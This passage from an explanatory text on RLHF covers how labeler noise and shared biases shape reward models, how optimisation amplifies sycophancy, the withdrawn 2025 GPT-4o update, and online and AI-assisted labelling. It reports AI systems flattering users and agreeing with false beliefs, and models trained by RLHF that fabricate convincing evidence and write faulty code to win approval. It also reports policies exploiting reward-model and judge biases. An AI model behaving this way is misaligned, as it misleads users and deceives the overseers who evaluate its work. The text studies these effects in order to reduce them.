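Suppose labelers record the wrong choice in 10% of comparisons, regardless of what the answers contain. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 82% of labels will favour A (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead in score shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random errors shrink every score gap without reversing any.

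A developer who knows the error rate ε can undo the shrinkage by changing the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random errors, this loss equals the loss on error-free labels, but the estimate is noisier. For closely matched answers, reaching the same precision takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, where ε is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

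Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's comparison data and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at an error rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. Accuracy showed little of this damage, falling by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed.

With half the labels reversed, best-of-N selection did no better than picking at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising with N. Those scores also tended to rise with answer length (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.16 with the original labels). A model can't learn a preference for length from random labels, so this preference probably came from the pretrained network, as the preferences for "freedom" and "love" did.

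Errors that raters share don't average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of the labels come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose one kind of answer. This moves the overall share by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. Chance typically moves the share by about 5 points with 100 labels, which hides the shift, but by only half a point with 10,000, so the reward model can learn the shift accurately.

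A preference of 53% corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. Under the ideal policy, this gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/β), which is 1.13 at β = 1 and 3.3 at β = 0.1.

The paper suggests that labelers under prolonged stress may come to prefer immediately comforting answers. This hypothesis has no direct evidence from preference labelling, and the numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that labelers share. Having many labelers does not protect against this either. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200 and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels are only as precise as those of about 48 independent people.

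Checking whether labelers agree will not expose an error they share, and many developers may not check agreement at all. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most major RLHF papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

### When agreement with false beliefs grows

The best-studied shared error leads to **sycophancy**, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For example, if a user asks whether unused muscle turns into fat and adds that they think it does, the sycophantic answer is yes.

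Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition under which optimisation makes this behaviour more common. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Under the ideal policy, the average of g is the reference policy's average of g × exp(r/β) divided by its average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the original average of g gives

change in the share of agreeing answers = covariance of g and exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β)

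with both quantities on the right calculated under the reference policy. The denominator is always positive, so agreement grows exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward. The formula holds for any behaviour, including accuracy and politeness.

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, and the reward model's scores depend only on whether an answer agrees. The table shows the share of agreeing answers under the ideal policy.

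| β | Agreeing scores 0.5 higher | Agreeing scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.3% |

A gap of 0.5 means labelers prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, training on this moderate preference produces a policy that almost always agrees. If labelers instead prefer the other answer 62% of the time, the same training nearly eliminates sycophancy.

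The starting share matters too, because a model that is confident of the facts has few sycophantic answers to amplify.

Weak optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, so it can have the opposite effect. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 5. Corrections average only 0.25, so under weak optimisation (β = 5) agreement rises from 30% to about 33%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), the excellent corrections get much more weight, and agreement falls to 12%. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling has a similar effect, because it also favours whichever behaviour is most common among the top-scoring answers.

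### How labelers' preferences create the reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one give direct evidence of how much labelers value agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, then in these pairs the average reward of the agreeing answer minus that of the correcting one equals the average log odds that people choose the agreeing answer.

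Average log odds and overall win rate can rank two kinds of answer in opposite orders. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the tenth endorses something absurd and has a 1% chance. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but they score about 0.09 points lower than corrections on average, because the tenth answer's very low odds outweigh the slight advantage of the other nine.

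If labelers reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself, even when the dataset is balanced between the two sides.

Labellers may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Meta's labellers and Chatbot Arena's voters did. They have not tested this, but they cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness.

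### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average.

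The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure may also reflect style, since the two sets of instructions could have produced different tones as well as different positions. Some prompts also don't involve a real error, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from another model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The theory makes this result likely, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the test shows that a gap measured on answers written on instruction also applies to another model's ordinary answers.

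A version of that second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised version. This comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the reward gap as the cause. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) interprets the work as showing that whether RLHF increases sycophancy depends on bias in the preference comparisons.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

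The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company also reports that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

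Adding a reward signal can change the direction of training even if the original signal is sound. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.2 points lower than disagreement, and user feedback scores it 0.6 points higher. The combined reward is then higher for agreement whenever user feedback has more than a quarter of the weight.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so it was likely to share the error. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

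The account is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. OpenAI described its assessment as early and published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing on a given prompt is

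λ = β × log(average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) among the others)

or zero if this is negative. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest one, in KL divergence, to the ordinary ideal policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. In the 30% example, λ is 0.5 at every β, which exactly cancels the advantage. The share of agreeing answers returns to 30% but does not fall below it.

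At β = 0.25, the penalty lowers the example policy's average score by 0.23 points, all of it reward for agreeing. The researchers did not train a real policy with their penalty, so it is unknown whether one would also become less helpful. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The method needs a detector for answers that agree with the user, and training must apply the penalty only where the user is wrong. Otherwise the policy would learn to contradict people who are right. Agreement can also be implicit, as when an answer leaves out inconvenient facts, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, so the researchers also derive a single value that stops agreement from increasing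 on average.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models can also learn to prefer a style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. A language model rewrote each answer to be longer, more list-like, heavier on jargon, vaguer or more flattering, then rewrote it again to remove the change, so both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

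The reward models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so the preference for lists reflects human taste. But on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority. Across all five features, the strength of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12).

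In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, labelers preferred the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer had structure. They preferred the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one had jargon. These preferences are not necessarily mistakes. Experts use technical terms, so jargon and useful knowledge often appear together, and a reward model can learn to score jargon highly when labelers preferred the answer for its knowledge. Policy training can then increase the jargon without adding knowledge.

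To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one. The models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
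| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery and agreement | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The last two features got worse because the reward models had not been overvaluing them. The models had favored lists as much as people did, and flattery slightly less. A developer therefore has to measure a bias before correcting it. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, but the researchers did not test whether policies trained with the corrected reward models write better answers.

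### Answers that labelers can't judge well

Shared errors are especially likely when labelers lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer about a passage and 10 minutes to judge each program. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens.

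| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote. Models trained instead on true correctness misled people far less often.

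Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. During training on the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that the policy usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model couldn't check an argument against the full passage. After fixing these problems in one of the experiments, Chandna and colleagues found no evidence for the original claim, though they did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates labelers who have no time to check a long text. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence about RLHF in cases where neither the policy nor the reward model can tell what is true than about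 RLHF in general.

Wu asked fifty participants to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. The experiment suggests that asking labelers to explain their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

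*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so errors tend to cluster there rather than occur at the uniform rate that the corrected DPO loss assumes. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal nearly vanished, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. One reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss gives close pairs more influence on training.

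### When more labels help

More labels help when errors don't depend on what the answers contain. If the errors favour a certain kind of answer, more labels from the same people under the same conditions only measure that bias more precisely. Suppose 100,000 comparisons have a 3-point bias towards agreement. Adding another 100,000 from the same source leaves the bias at 3 points, while adding 100,000 from labelers without the bias reduces it to 1.5.

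Giving labelers more time, reference material or tools for checking can improve the labels, as can hiring people who know the subject. If the conjecture about prompt authors is right, having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers would also help. The choice of pairs also matters, since even many comparisons of birthday poems would do little to reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which could avoid labelers' biases. But models have biases too. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three leading language models of early 2025 preferred the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Replacing human labels with labels from those models would have made the bias toward flattery worse.

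## Collecting new labels on the policy's own samples

The value of a new label depends on which answers it compares. In the made-up padding example, the reference policy produced a padded answer only 0.1% of the time, so about 0.2% of pairs drawn from it would compare a padded answer with an ordinary one. After training at β = 0.25, the policy produces padded answers 85% of the time, and 25% of its pairs do. A hundred labels on the trained policy's answers therefore give as much evidence about padding as 12,500 labels on the reference policy's answers.

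Each of these labels also has a large effect on the reward model, because the model's predictions are far off. It gives a padded answer an 88% chance of beating a good one, but by the true scores, people would pick the good answer 95% of the time. New labels also add information about what people want, which further scores from the old reward model don't.

### Weekly rounds in 2022

Anthropic's early assistant is the best-documented example of collecting labels repeatedly. Bai and colleagues gathered comparisons in three stages, using answers from better models each time.

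| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter model without preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, usually with the best of 16 answers chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

An experiment on the first two stages showed why a third was needed. Bai and colleagues split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The researchers attributed this gap to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring answers.

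In the third stage, crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and each round of retraining used all the comparisons collected so far. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so crowdworkers worked with several versions of the policy at once.

The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model chose the same answer as the crowdworkers 74% of the time on first-stage data, 70% on second-stage data and 67% on third-stage data.

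To check that the benefit didn't come from having more data, they trained one policy on 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports collecting comparisons of better answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N selection. The crowdworkers' judgement had probably also improved during the project.

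### Updating after every 64 labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) shortened the cycle from a week to the time needed to collect 64 labels. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. They had 200,000 training prompts and collected one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. They compared four methods, all with reward models and policies of about the same size.

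| Method | Answers that receive labels | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from the start on all the data so far |
| Online | Two of 16 answers from the current policy, chosen at random | Slightly, after every 64 labels |
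| Information-directed | The two of those 16 answers that the reward model is least sure how to compare | Slightly, after every 64 labels |

The periodic method resembles Anthropic's weekly rounds. Shorter periods give better results but require retraining both models more often. The online methods avoid the retraining by adjusting the existing models.

After each batch of labels, the online methods update the reward model. They then train the policy on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. They repeat the policy step on another 64 prompts, using only the reward model's scores. The reward model therefore scores about 32 answers for every label collected.

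The KL penalty uses a moving average of the policy's recent weights as its reference, instead of the fixed reference policy. It therefore limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move.

### A small push that prevents collapse

Online training had a known weakness: policies improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that each answer in a pair receives:

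signal = predicted chance of beating the other answer − 1/2 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives A an 80% chance of beating B. Without ε, the signals are +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, so training pushes A up as hard as it pushes B down. With an ε of 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse but produced worse policies.

The paper doesn't explain why such a small term matters. As explained earlier for baselines, adding a constant to every signal doesn't change the average update when tokens are sampled from the policy's full distribution. In this study, each token is sampled from only the policy's five most likely choices, so a positive constant shifts probability towards those five tokens and away from all the others. This may be why the text doesn't degenerate.

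### Finding the pair in dispute

The information-directed method needs a reward model that also estimates how uncertain its scores are. Asghari and colleagues built one by adding 100 small scoring networks to a single pretrained network, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each scoring network has a part that training adjusts and a part that keeps its random starting weights. The random parts make the 100 scores differ. Where labels are plentiful, training adjusts the other parts to cancel these differences, so large differences should remain only where the labels provide little information.

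Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every scoring network estimates the probability that people will prefer the first answer. The method then requests a label for the pair on which the networks' estimates vary most.

This differs from choosing the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. Suppose half the networks give A a 90% chance of beating B and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and a label gives about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If all 100 networks give A a 50% chance, the average is the same, but a label gives no information about which networks are right.

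In an example from the paper, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The least disputed pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most disputed pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

All 100 scoring networks use the same pretrained features, so they can share errors, like the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Disagreement among the networks doesn't expose these shared errors, though a label may still reveal one by chance.

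### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The periodic and online methods also did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from each new label, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online method that used a reward model.

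The labels in the experiment came from a reward model instead of people. The model, which was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scored both answers, and a random draw based on the Bradley–Terry probability decided which one won. The same model then compared the finished policies with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, so any quirk a policy learned from its labels would have counted as an improvement in the final test.

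The simulated labels were also easier to learn from than human ones in some respects. They followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the trained reward models assumed. They varied randomly, but without the changes in attention or differences in taste found among people. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the trained models, which made its preferences hard to copy.

Using the method with human labelers would mean collecting 20,000 labels in about 310 batches, with the models changing after each batch. Other teams will also find the result hard to check, because the paper deliberately leaves out details needed to reproduce it.

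### The thousandfold figure

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. This 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the same type of curve to the results of each method:

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The constant a is the number of labels at which the win rate passes 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If one method has a larger b than another, its gain in labels keeps growing. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training.

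The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the prediction extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison with the starting model. If either levelled off before that, the gain could be very different. The square-root-of-log ceiling doesn't resolve this uncertainty because it assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance.

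A huge reduction in the number of labels needed can also correspond to a modest difference between policies. If b were 0.1 for offline training, using 1,000 times as many labels would only halve the share of comparisons the trained policy loses.

### Which pairs are worth labelling

Other studies disagree about which comparisons are most useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends labeling near-ties and gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label gives about the gap between two answers' scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. A label on an even pair therefore carries about five times as much information as one on a pair where p is 95%. But labelers may find near-ties hard to judge and simply guess.

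In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that uncertain pairs were a poor choice for DPO. They had 30 open models answer each prompt, tried several methods of choosing one pair of answers, and had a language model judge the chosen pair. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the labelled pairs.

| How they chose the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy's average gain on four tests | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
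|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 points | 29.7 points |
| Large predicted gap, with random variation (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 points | 31.2 points |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 points | 33.9 points |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 points | 31.8 points |

With either large-gap method, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full original dataset. Choosing uncertain pairs did not harm reward models. It beat random choice by 1.9 points, just below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful.

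The difference between DPO and reward models may explain why uncertain pairs worked for Asghari and colleagues. In DPO, each pair both teaches the preference and trains the policy, so the policy learns little from two similar answers. Asghari and colleagues instead requested labels on disputed pairs to improve the reward model, and trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. No study has tested this explanation directly.

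Careful selection doesn't always help. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a method for DPO on fresh samples that picks the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest gap according to the policy. They found no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs across several judges and models with up to 7 billion parameters, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that fresh answers from a well-pretrained model are already varied and relevant enough for random choice to work well.

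Selection did help one model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained for harmlessness. Training on randomly chosen pairs occasionally made the model collapse, and with two of the judges its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of about 10 to 12 points. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which didn't use disagreement between reward models, so their result doesn't contradict the DeepMind study.

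### What theory adds

Many theoretical methods rely on optimism, which means favouring answers whose rewards are uncertain but could be high. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can waste labels. Suppose answer A is better than B and C but doesn't appear in the first few comparisons. How B and C compare with A is uncertain, so the method makes the policy write B and C more often. People then compare B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A.

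They prove that, in a simple case, one such method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores divided by β. If the range is 20 times β, it can stay stuck for more than 240 million rounds.

Comparing each new answer with one from the fixed reference policy produces labels with almost no information if the reference policy's answers are much worse, because the new answer nearly always wins. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard rises as training proceeds.

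For this method, they prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. But the proof covers only a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and the bound grows with the length of the list. The result is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to compare than for estimating how many labels a language model would need.

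Comparing answers one pair at a time would leave most labelers waiting. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose batches of informative comparisons so that people can label them in parallel.

### AI feedback and written rubrics

A developer can also have a language model label the policy's new answers, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Labels then arrive fast enough to update the policy after every small batch, and people write the instructions for the judging model instead of labeling the answers themselves.

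In Anthropic's 2022 constitutional AI method, for example, those instructions were a list of written principles. A rubric is a more specific set of criteria for scoring an answer. The judge in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won.

A rubric can convey more information than a choice between two answers. By the earlier estimate of 1 to 3 bits per token, a 400-token rubric contains 400 to 1,200 bits. At 0.36 bits per label, it would take at least 1,100 to 3,300 human comparisons to convey as much. Where the rubric's wording is vague, however, its interpretation depends on the judge's own preferences.

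Rubrics can also be written for a single comparison. For each pair that its annotators checked, *Skywork-Reward-V2* used language models to describe the task and how subjective or controversial it was, list the qualities a user would want, and write a guideline for choosing. In a sample of 500, people rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

Human labels improved the reward model more when labelers had guidance and tools. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had checked without help raised the average to 71.4. The average was 72.1 when labelers saw the descriptions and guidelines, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. The paper acknowledges that labelers who follow a guideline have less freedom to express their own preferences, so the labels may miss minority views.

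### Sending doubtful cases to people

Mixed schemes let a model label most pairs and save human effort for the ones it probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o label a whole dataset, trained a reward model on those labels, then measured how strongly the reward model agreed with each one. Strong agreement suggested an easy pair that GPT-4o had labelled correctly. Strong disagreement suggested a mistake, so the program reversed the label automatically. People judged pairs with slightly less disagreement, where it was unclear whether the label was right.

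The researchers then trained a new reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process. They counted each human label several times and left out many of the doubtful AI labels. They did this on a quarter of the dataset, then used the final reward model to relabel all of it. People labelled 6% of Anthropic's comparison data and 7% of a set of Reddit summaries.

The table shows how often policies trained with DPO on each version of the labels beat the supervised model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

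| Source of labels | Anthropic's comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think their method beat all-human labelling because it removed noisy labels, but it still needed human labels. In a test on Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy started at 75.0% and after five rounds was 87.7% with human labels and 75.7% without them. It was only 75.8% when the program used the human labels but neither gave them extra weight nor removed doubtful AI labels.

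Collecting 6% of the labels may take more than 6% of the work, since the doubtful pairs are probably harder to judge. The accuracies here are well above the 67–74% that Bai and colleagues' reward model reached on its own test sets, which suggests that these test labels were more consistent than the crowdworkers' original choices.

The Skywork team used a mixed scheme on a much larger scale. Humans fully checked fewer than 500,000 of its 26 million training pairs, or less than 2%. The true share may be much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels.

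The team tested each new reward model against the human labels and looked for unlabelled pairs that resembled its mistakes. Several language models then labelled these pairs after seeing up to eight similar human-labelled examples. After eight rounds, the program kept or corrected the remaining pairs without human labels, based on whether their existing labels agreed with the language models and with reward models from the earlier rounds.

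In a smaller test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, whereas human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than filtering without them. The team also measured how often each labelling method agreed with the final human labels.

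| Who labelled the pair | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison in this table is biased towards the mixed methods, because the people who made the final labels were allowed to use language models. A test on trained policies gives better evidence. Reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model's average score on four chat tests from 33.2 to 40.9. Training the same starting model with the team's previous reward model, also 8 billion parameters, lowered its score from 33.2 to 31.6.

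Both projects improved the labels on existing pairs and did not label new answers from a policy in training. They therefore show how to save human effort, but not how well a mixed scheme would correct a reward model as the policy changes.

### What the judge's biases add

A judging model applies the same biases to every pair. The Skywork team found that different language models had their own strong biases, especially on questions with several good answers or none. The team combined the judgments of several models to reduce these biases, but this helps only where the models' biases differ. Tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that leading models can share a bias toward flattery that people don't have.

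If the judge that labels the samples also evaluates the finished policy, a policy that has learned the judge's errors will appear to have improved. Oh and colleagues saw this with DeBERTa, a small and weak judge. Policies trained on its labels often won more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa, while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10 points.

Sending doubtful cases to people catches inconsistent errors better than consistent ones. If the judge nearly always prefers the more flattering answer, the reward model will learn this preference and agree strongly with the judge's labels. Xu and colleagues' method would then treat these pairs as easy and rarely show them to people. The method also checks some confident cases, but this check covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to find major misunderstandings of the task. The Skywork team's approach has a better chance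 of finding such a bias because it compares the reward model with human labels even where the reward model is confident, but it can find only biases that affect the pairs people have labelled.
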